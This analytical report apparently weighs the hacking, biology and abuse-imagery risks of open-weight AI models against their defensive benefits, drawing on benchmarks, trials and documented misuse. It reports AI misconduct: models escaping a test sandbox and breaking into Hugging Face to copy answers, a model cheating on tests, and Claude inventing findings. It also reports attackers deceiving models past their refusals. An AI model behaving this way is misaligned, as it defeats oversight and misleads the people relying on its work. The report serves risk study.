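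The newest result comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from Moonshot, performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

| Test of hacking ability | Open model | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
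| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, combined score | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, combined score | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4–5 months |

AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July, but open models have become much more skilled. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in the spring, and in July AISI could not say whether open models would repeat them. One open model has now reached the level of Mythos 5 on the new networks.

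It isn't clear whether open models are further behind in hacking than in other skills. Epoch AI found an average general lag of four months since January 2026 (its October 2025 estimate was three), which is shorter than its figure for hacking. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which was about six months behind in general ability and four in hacking.

The lag also varies a lot between open models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in general ability and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. The best open model matters most for marginal risk, because criminals can choose which one to download.

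### Tests of individual models

In August 2025, OpenAI ran the first prominent test of how capable an attacker could make an open model. Before publishing gpt-oss, the company trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared them with other models. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Two Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

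These results show that how much gpt-oss added depends on the baseline. It added little compared with other open models, but much more compared with a world without AI, because a near-expert adviser on laboratory problems had become free to download. OpenAI acknowledged that the release could add some biological capability, but considered the increase small and published the weights.

More recent tests have concentrated on hacking. Several use ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI scores the model by how many of 16 achievements it reaches, as a share of the total, ranging from crashing V8 to running any code an attacker chooses. CAISI's other main hacking test, CTF-Archive, has 285 difficult puzzles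 from an online training site for security students.

| Model | Access | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hosted | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Hosted | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hosted, vetted users only | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI tested the hosted models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The public uses them with those safeguards on, so a criminal with an ordinary account would probably get less from them than these scores suggest.

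UK AISI and CAISI also used ExploitBench to assess Kimi K3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that the model ran arbitrary code in none of the 41 tasks. With so small a sample, a model with a success rate of up to about 7% could still plausibly fail every task, assuming the tasks were a random selection.

GLM-5.3 followed in August and was much stronger. Baptista and Chen report Zhipu's own comparison of it with Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding and confirming flaws, scoring 84.5% against 83.8% on a test called CyberGym, but clearly worse at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench. Mythos 5 also gained much more from extra time in a timed test of attack development, going from 181 completed tasks in two hours to 247 in six, while GLM-5.3 went from 105 to 130.

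Several outside testers have since examined GLM-5.3. In its 17 September assessment, CAISI judged it the most capable open model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This finding agrees with the rise in Zhipu's own ExploitBench scores.

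Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with the April version of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 produced working browser attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14%), a difference that chance could easily explain. On this measure, a skill that Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders was available to anyone less than five months later. The paper concludes that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though it can also help defenders.

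AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 longer, multistage attacks, and the model completed 3 of them at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the leading closed models did better. Completing an attack once in several attempts is less useful against a real company, where a failed attempt may alert the security staff, but it is still useful to a criminal who can attack many companies.

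*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) notes that this was a controlled test and that Firefox has more than 200 million users.

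Skilled people could already work out an attack from a published fix, so the marginal risk comes from the low price and how little skill the user may need. That risk would be smaller if browser makers delivered fixes as soon as they published them.

These tests are strong evidence that the best open models of late 2026 add more to criminals' hacking ability than those of a year earlier. They don't show how many extra crimes will follow, because that also depends on how many criminals use the models and how quickly defenders respond.

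### Trials with novices in biology

Researchers can measure uplift directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without a model and comparing the results. Kapoor and colleagues cite two such studies from 2024. In one, Mouton and colleagues at the think tank RAND had small teams plan biological attacks on paper, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were.

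OpenAI's trial had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Those with GPT-4 as well as the internet gave slightly more accurate answers about the steps of making a biological weapon than those with only the internet. The average gain was 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are now old, and neither included laboratory work.

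Active Site, a research organisation, ran a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The novices attempted five practical tasks, such as growing cells, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic material.

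Only 4 of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks. The group with models had a higher success rate in four of the five separate tasks. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

Active Site also analyzed the tasks together and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have somewhat reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. But so few people finished the sequence that the trial probably could not have detected even a doubling of the completion rate from 5% to 10%.

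*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models also did better than experts who used only the internet.

The Active Site trial measured the uplift from having a model, not the marginal risk of publishing one. To measure marginal risk, a trial would need another group, using an open model with its refusals removed, to compare with people using hosted models as the public gets them. Publishing the weights would add little if hosts' safeguards rarely stopped the people using hosted models, but if the safeguards usually stopped them, the uplift from the open model could be almost entirely marginal risk.

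### Why test scores and real uplift differ

The two biology trials published in 2026 suggest that a model can greatly improve people's written answers without helping them much in the laboratory. A novice with correct instructions may still contaminate the cells or fail to notice that something has gone wrong. The model can't detect the mistake unless the user describes it or provides a photograph. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2024 that access to information might not be the main barrier to a biological attack.

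In the computer-based study, models working alone often scored higher than novices who were using them, perhaps because the novices asked poor questions or rejected good answers. A benchmark that tests the model alone would therefore overestimate what these novices could do with it, though people may get better at using models with practice.

Contamination can also make scores too high. Zhipu described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a private software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Models sometimes cheat as well. According to Pogorelec, Irregular caught GLM-5.3 cheating to reach correct answers.

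Other errors make models look less dangerous than they are. A laboratory trial takes months to run and publish, so by the time Active Site's results appeared, better models had replaced the ones it tested. Testers also limit how long a model can work. CAISI allowed 300 messages for each ExploitBench task, while a criminal with a private copy can continue for as long as they are willing to pay for electricity. CAISI also left in place GLM-5.2's built-in refusals, which a determined criminal would remove.

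Test scores are probably a better guide to uplift in hacking than in biology. A hacking agent can carry out much of the attack itself, so less depends on the user's skill, and the test environment uses the same kind of software as the target. The main difference between the tests and real attacks is that real companies have people and programs looking for intruders. AISI's July tests used simulated networks with no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so they probably made attacks look easier than they would be against a well-defended company.

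## What illegal use has been observed

Most of the documented crimes committed with language models involved hosted models, partly because hosts keep records. A host can examine suspicious conversations, link accounts and publish what it finds. When someone runs a downloaded copy, no company receives the conversations, so investigators usually learn of criminal use only if the criminal makes a mistake or the police seize a computer.

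Some hosts also publish nothing about illegal use. *Dark models*, an opinion article by Kang Lee (2026), says Chinese developers do not report crimes people commit with their models. Saxe told ChinaTalk that no part of the US government tracks how attackers use AI. Nobody can directly observe how ransomware gangs use AI, so researchers would have to estimate this use statistically.

Even the hosts that publish cases see only part of the illegal use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used its model Claude through access keys stolen from paying customers, so the activity appeared under the customers' names. Other criminals sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly sent the buyers' requests to a different model. A buyer who later committed a crime would have been wrong about which model they had used. The number of published cases therefore can't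 show whether criminals prefer hosted or open models.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

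Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack and decided which stolen data to keep. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If four hours of the model's work needs ten minutes of review, one person could in principle supervise 24 intrusions at once.

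The percentage measures the model's share of the work, not how much it added to what the attackers could do without it. A state-sponsored group could have hired more hackers, and the attackers mostly used ordinary security tools that anyone can obtain. The model probably saved them labour more than it gave them new abilities.

The case supports both sides of the argument about hosting. The attackers deceived Claude about their purpose, and its safeguards did not stop them at first. But Anthropic noticed the pattern, banned the accounts over the next ten days and warned the victims.

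### Hosted models in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. They involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models. These are some of the main criminal and espionage cases:

| Who used Claude | Targets | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| A group linked to Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Email stolen from at least eight organisations |
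| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion gang | Companies including an airline and an energy firm | More than a terabyte of data stolen from one technology provider |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 companies and government agencies | Students' data and citizens' records stolen |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations, including European parties and media outlets | Access to the internal systems of at least 14 |
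| A Chinese app studio | Users of more than 20 dating apps | At least 25,000 people drawn into conversations with AI personas |

The activist's campaign is the best evidence that a model can replace a team. One person broke into at least 14 organisations, then built a search site that exposed the names of people linked to a political movement. The campaign ran for a month on stolen access keys.

Anthropic says that none of the intrusions depended on a technique new to defenders. The criminals worked faster and on more targets at once. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. But it has no comparison with the same people working without AI, so how much AI helped them is a matter of judgement. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable, and ordinary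 misuse may be much less effective.

The dating apps are the largest fraud in the report. During two weeks in April 2026, the studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on apps it advertised as fully human. Users paid to keep sending messages. The personas produced about 2.36 million messages, or up to 94 for each person they talked to. The studio also hired real people for video calls, about one for every three personas, to convince users the apps were genuine.

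Claude almost never refused, because the studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play product and no single conversation revealed the deception. The studio used other companies' models to edit the personas' pictures and suggest replies for the hired workers. Hallucination hardly matters in a fraud like this, since the operator wants the model to invent a person.

The report also describes weapons work. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Five biology cases involved working scientists whose research could serve medicine or weapons, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. These cases show that people with laboratory access want help from the best models and will hide their location to get it, but none is a known attempt at a biological attack.

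Two of the cases show how people combine models. A company serving virologists adapted its software so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to write a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards and was meant to get around a law that requires a court order for some records. It uses models on the agency's own machines, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant. A ban by the model's host can therefore come too late if the criminal needs the hosted model only to build something.

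### Invented findings as an obstacle

In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Such errors especially hinder an attack with many steps, because each step depends on the one before. Suppose an attack has five steps and the model reports correctly on each one 90% of the time. If nobody checks the reports, the chance that all five are correct is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If checking catches nine out of ten errors and the model corrects them, each report is correct 99% of the time, and the chance rises to 95%.

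Attackers have since automated much of the checking. In one case from Anthropic's 2026 report, a Russian-speaking criminal's software retested each finding and kept only those that gave working access. The French-speaking activist had agents review findings from several models. The group with the two undergraduates tested its attack programs on its own copies of the target products.

SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes similar checks in the software used in an attack on Taiwan in July 2026. The software discarded seven false findings and accepted others only after six rounds of verification. Before one step, it estimated a 99% chance of success, and the step worked for 84 of 85 accounts (98.8%). One good estimate doesn't prove that the software was generally well calibrated, and nobody knows how many false findings it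 failed to catch.

Hallucination limits criminal hackers less than it did in 2025. This would be true even if models still made up as much as before, because a computer can quickly test whether a password works. Hallucination should remain an obstacle for longer in biology, where a novice who receives a plausible but false laboratory instruction may need weeks to discover the mistake and may not know which instruction caused it.

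In June 2026, Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that many of the AI-written attack programs researchers had found in real use weren't very good. He thought most criminals still lacked the skill to use AI on a much larger scale.

### Attacks with open models

The clearest published case involves one of DeepSeek's models. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) summarises a July report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A Chinese-speaking hacker gave an AI agent one instruction and let it choose the targets. The agent accidentally exposed its files to the internet, which let Unit 42 read the complete record.

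The hacker had also set up Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming tools but did not use either for attacks. OpenAI confirmed that its model had refused requests and that the company had disabled an account linked to the hacker. Unit 42 thinks these controls probably led the hacker to choose the most permissive model. The case is direct evidence that hosts' safeguards have some effect and that a criminal can avoid them by changing models. It doesn't show that published weights were essential, since DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service.

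The campaign achieved little. The agent attempted attacks on more than 460 targets but broke into none by itself. Working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organisations and, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, gained control of 11 other systems. Unit 42 warned that the agent had failed only narrowly, because targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable.

The agent had no successes in 460 attempts, so its true success rate against similar targets was probably below about 0.7%, if the attempts were independent. A rate that low could still be profitable for someone who can attack many thousands of systems at little cost.

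A second report concerns state-linked groups. Lee cites a Bloomberg article of 24 August 2026 in which the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 said that Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models. TeamT5's chief analyst said DeepSeek had "very low cyber guardrails."

This is the strongest sign so far that open models have increased the number of attacks, but TeamT5 counted attacks, not successful intrusions, and the groups may have had other reasons to attack more. Large-scale scanning for weak systems also began well before AI agents. Lee describes a platform that a Chinese contractor had operated since 2018 and that the US Justice Department took offline in August. CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) cites a government count of 2.6 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on Taiwan in 2025, up 6% from 2024.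 An increase by a few groups would be hard to see in such a large number.

Criminals also discuss open models. Baker told Axios that members of Russian-language forums were talking about how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. Such discussions show interest in a model but not how many crimes followed. A researcher at the security company Halcyon said that criminals who used to buy specialised chatbots or stolen access keys can now make their own tools from a downloaded model.

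### The attack on Taiwan's government

The July 2026 attack on Taiwan is the best-known case attributed to open models, but the evidence for that attribution is weak. The Israeli security company Dream found an archive of about 1,400 files that the attackers had left online. Over four days, up to eight AI agents at a time mapped 21 government systems, took control of 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They also scanned Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses.

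Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that attackers abroad had combined conventional hacking with AI agents, but did not name a country. Dream found internal reports written in the simplified Chinese characters used in mainland China, which suggests a Chinese operator. However, Tenable notes that no other company had confirmed a link to the Chinese state.

The open-source part of the attack was the agent software, two free programs called Hermes and OpenClaw. Such software lets a model use tools and carry out a long task, but it does not include a model and can work with either a hosted or a downloaded one. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* reports that Dream could not determine which model the attackers used. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* attributes the attack to "open-source artificial intelligence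 models," which goes further than Dream's evidence.

According to SecureWorld, the models at first refused to carry out parts of the attack, but the operators persuaded them to comply. This is weak evidence that the attackers used hosted models or unmodified open ones, since anyone with a downloaded model could have used a version without refusals.

Reports also differ on how independent the agents were. In SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI assisted cyberattack on government systems*, Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, called the attack "near-autonomous rather than completely independent" because people chose the targets and built the system. Dream says the system required careful adjustment. The attack shows what a capable operator can do with AI agents, but it doesn't establish what a novice could do with a downloaded model.

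Similar cases have followed. Trend Micro traced intrusions at six Mexican government bodies, over nine days around New Year 2026, to a group working with an AI agent. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published later, in November 2026, describes one operator who used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services.

### Sexual-abuse imagery

The link between open models and crime is much better established for sexual imagery, though this involves image and video generators, not language models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. In 2023 it had warned that offenders could download everything they needed and make pictures offline, where nobody could detect it.

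In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation against a group that shared AI-generated images of child abuse. The main suspect, a Dane, had run a website where people paid to see images he had made.

The Foundation's figures count only the material it found, so they depend on how it searched as well as on how much material exists. They also don't show which model made each video. But better searching probably doesn't explain such a large increase, which is consistent with Kapoor and colleagues' judgement in 2024 that open image generators add considerably to this kind of crime. Once the image exists, an offender needs no further skill or equipment, whereas a hacker with a working attack program still has to find a victim and avoid detection.

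### Black October

In October 2026, researchers and companies disclosed an unusual number of critical software flaws, including one called PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a platform that many companies use to develop software. People began calling the month "Black October." As Lambert recounts, the Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, and reports of successful hacks increased. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

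Lambert thinks the cyber risks of AI began to materialise with the disclosures. This claim is about AI in general, and Lambert does not attribute the flaws or the thefts to a particular model, open or hosted. Lambert also treats the Binance case as weak evidence, because criminals were stealing from cryptocurrency firms long before capable AI existed.

A disclosure is a report of a software flaw, often made so that the software's maker can fix it. In August, Zhipu said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, according to Axios. An increase in disclosures can therefore partly reflect defenders using the same models that people fear. Saxe told ChinaTalk earlier in 2026 that defenders were fixing tens of thousands of flaws with AI's help, while attackers mostly deceived people or exploited known flaws.

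The number of flaws disclosed isn't enough to show how many are exploited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers normally disclose 100 critical flaws a month and criminals exploit 5 of them before users install the fix. If AI raises disclosures to 300 and the share stays the same, criminals exploit 15. If companies also use AI to deliver fixes faster and the share falls from 5% to 1%, criminals exploit only 3.

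### Lambert's claim and its revision

A few weeks before the term "Black October" appeared, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Anthropic's Mythos had become public in April. Some people had warned that Mythos could destabilise society if criminals obtained it. GLM-5.3, which anyone had been able to download for over a month, was by Lambert's estimate as capable as Mythos. Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and concluded that an open Mythos would have accelerated existing cybercrime trends without creating a new kind of danger.

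On 30 October Lambert kept most of this argument but accepted that "fine" was too vague. Lambert now expected companies to have to change how they maintain software, at considerable cost and after a turbulent period, and gave more credit to those who had predicted instability, such as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who expected "chaos." Lambert thought the chaos had so far mainly affected companies that run large digital products, but that this could change. Lambert still considered stronger warnings exaggerated, including the podcaster Rob Wiblin's prediction of "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos.

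Public infrastructure was still working nine weeks after Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, which counts against the most alarming short-term predictions. GLM-5.3 is a reasonable proxy for the April version of Mythos in at least one respect, since Fasano and colleagues found that the two produced working browser attacks at similar rates.

The comparison is weaker evidence about what an open release in April would have done. The defenders who received Mythos that month had almost five months to repair software before GLM-5.3's weights appeared. A public release in April would have given attackers the same ability before most of those repairs were made. The mild outcome in September may therefore be partly due to the delay.

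Nine weeks is also a short time to judge by, because spies often try to stay undetected for months and a criminal who has downloaded a model needs time to build working tools around it. Investigators could later find that attacks with GLM-5.3 began in September, which would mean the early calm was misleading. Lambert's original claim will look much stronger if they find few such attacks after a year of searching.

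The October wave also does not show that open models were responsible for the harm. To establish that, investigators would need to recover the attackers' files, as Unit 42 did, and identify the model in many separate cases. They would also need to ask whether the same criminals could have used a hosted model or an older open one.

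## What the benefits of open release amount to

The benefits of an open release, like the crimes it enables, depend on what people would otherwise have used. A hospital that could have done the same work with a hosted model, or with last year's open model, gains little from the new weights. Researchers have measured the dangers of open models far more often than the benefits, and the best-documented benefits are in computer security.

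### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could develop attacks. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model that it never intended to release, and weakened both models' refusals for the test. The models had no direct internet access, but they got online through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages. According to OpenAI (2026), they then broke into Hugging Face's systems to copy the test answers from its database. In a later technical report, OpenAI attributed most of the intrusion to the research model.

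Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model that sorts security alerts helped the company detect the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Staff then used AI agents to rebuild the timeline of the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, and the company says it would usually take days.

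The team first tried hosted models for this analysis, which required sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The hosts' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

Fortune (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) wrote that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to detect the attack. But Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the later analysis and does not name the model that produced the alerts.

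In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng concludes that open models make cyber defence easier "and thus increase safety." The Hugging Face case is good evidence that they can make defence easier. Their effect on safety also depends on what attackers gain, which one investigation can't show. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has claimed that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, but a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* calls that overstated.

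The software developer Simon Willison (2026) argues more narrowly that unequal access to models is making it harder to secure software. Publishing weights is one remedy, but hosts can also give defenders wider access. Anthropic had announced a programme in May that lets security professionals work without certain safeguards. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI had a hosted model for security work and made it more permissive in June. But OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the break-in.

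If Hugging Face had already been a member, a hosted model would probably have analysed the log. But Hugging Face would still have had to send confidential data to another company, possibly the one whose models were attacking it.

### Zhipu's register and Project Glasswing

Zhipu (Z.ai) launched a public register of software flaws, *披露账本* ("disclosure ledger"), alongside GLM-5.3 in August. It listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them critical or high in severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports a much larger number for a closed model, Mythos Preview. About 50 partners with early access found more than 10,000 critical or high-severity flaws in roughly a month.

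These totals aren't comparable, because Glasswing's partners were mostly searching their own software, much of it private. Anthropic's separate scan of open-source projects is a closer comparison. The security company Trail of Bits runs a similar AI-assisted effort.

| Programme | Flaws listed or reported | Projects | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's register, August 2026 | 2,436 | 269 | 53 made public |
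| Anthropic's open-source scan, 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 680 | 629 fixed |
| Trail of Bits, August 2026 | 2,036 | 70 | 466 fixes accepted |

Zhipu's register lists about 9 flaws per project and Anthropic's scan found about 7.5, so the closed model had no obvious advantage on this crude measure. These counts reveal little about the quality of the findings, however. Anthropic (2026) had outside security firms check 6,376 of its models' findings, and they confirmed 94%, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to the software's maintainers without that check.

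Zhipu's total is also weak evidence for publishing weights. The consultancy noze found in *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* that one security firm, Clouditera, had submitted 56% of the flaws. Another security firm and two university laboratories submitted a further 30%. Much of the credit may therefore belong to specialists who could have used a hosted model. The register also appeared two weeks before GLM-5.3's weights did, so anyone who had used GLM-5.3 to find flaws by then had done so through restricted access.

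Zhipu could also run all of its "Open Source Shield" initiative from its own servers. Baptista and Chen report that under the initiative Zhipu will audit selected projects, provide access for defensive work and add code checking to its programming product.

### Repairs take longer than discoveries

By early November, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported by Anthropic and 23% of those reported by Trail of Bits. Both rates should rise because many reports were recent, but Anthropic wrote in May that progress now depended on how fast people could check, report and fix flaws. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

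Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates reports for large open-source projects, described their procedures as "bursting at the seams" in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026). One response is to filter the reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Anthropic also has a service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them, which leaves the checking to the maintainers, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026).

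Another free model that finds flaws is therefore less useful than one would expect from the number of flaws found. Suppose a project can fix 10 flaws a month. If better models raise the number of reports from 10 to 50, it still fixes 10, unless AI also writes and tests the repairs. Companies that control their own code can fix flaws faster. Anthropic's business customers fixed over 2,100 in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary hosted model.

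The unfixed flaws are dangerous because other people can find them too. In the same discussion, Red Hat engineer Clemens Lang argued that anyone who asks a model a similar question will get a similar result (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). Lang would treat every flaw found by a language model as already public.

### Who gains first from a fix

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because the changed code shows where the flaw was. The patch gap is the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 used this gap to attack six Firefox releases. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the test in more detail. The setup was meant to resemble an unsophisticated hacker with limited money.

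The Firefox releases came out between 17 September and 26 October. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to attack each one, and its fastest successful attack took 12 hours. Against the most recent versions, it needed a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported that flaw to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the team spent around $100,000 on them.

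The $1,000 cost of each Firefox attack excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, which included building a realistic test environment. A criminal would have to do some of that work too, but could then reuse it.

A simple calculation shows why delivery speed matters so much. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Assume that developers publish fixes at random times during the week, that each one goes into the next update, and that users install it at once. If an attacker needs *a* days to build an attack, users are exposed for (7 − *a*)²/14 days on average:

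- An attacker who needs 12 hours has 3.0 days.
- An attacker who needs two days has 1.8 days.
- With daily updates, the first attacker has about three hours and the second has no time at all.

Real delays are often longer because many people don't install updates promptly.

When attackers and defenders have the same model, attackers can benefit first from any fix that developers publish before shipping it, while defenders benefit first from flaws they find and repair before anyone else notices. Glasswing gave defenders several months to do this. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. The head start was useful but too short to make Firefox safe, since GLM-5.3 could still compromise it in September and October.

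Lambert thinks open models provide balance between attack and defence. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance. They recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster, which applies whether or not Lambert is right.

### Prices and use

Open models are usually cheaper, but the saving depends heavily on which hosted model they replace. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives these results from Artificial Analysis, which scores models on a general index and records the average cost of a task:

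| Model | Access | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 53 | $0.44 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 60 | $0.68 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 60 | $0.84 |
| Grok 4.6 | Hosted | 61 | $0.84 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Hosted | 63 | $2.34 |

A firm running 100,000 such tasks would save $166,000 by choosing GLM-5.3 over Opus 5, but only $16,000 by choosing it over Grok 4.6. Reports about GLM-5.2 in the summer also varied. Axios put its running cost at roughly half that of leading American models, while *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article in The Batch, put it at as little as a quarter.

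Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimated the savings across the whole market in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). They found that closed models handled about 80% of usage, measured in tokens, although these models cost six times as much as open ones on average. If users had switched whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on tests, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. They put the extra saving at $24.8 billion for 2025.

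Users could have saved that money but didn't. The same figures also allow a rough estimate of what open models were already saving. If an open model costs $1 for a given amount of text and a closed one costs $6, then 80 units of closed use and 20 of open use cost $500, compared with $600 if everyone used closed models. Open models therefore cut the bill by at most about a sixth. The true saving is smaller, because some people who use a cheap model would not have paid for an expensive one.

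The $24.8 billion estimate probably overstates the lost value. Users may have had good reasons to stay with a closed model that test scores don't capture, such as reliability, customer support or the cost of switching. Nagle has also advised the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter in favour of open weights. But the estimate leaves out any pressure that open models put on the prices of closed ones. It also predates every model in the table.

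### Research that used the weights

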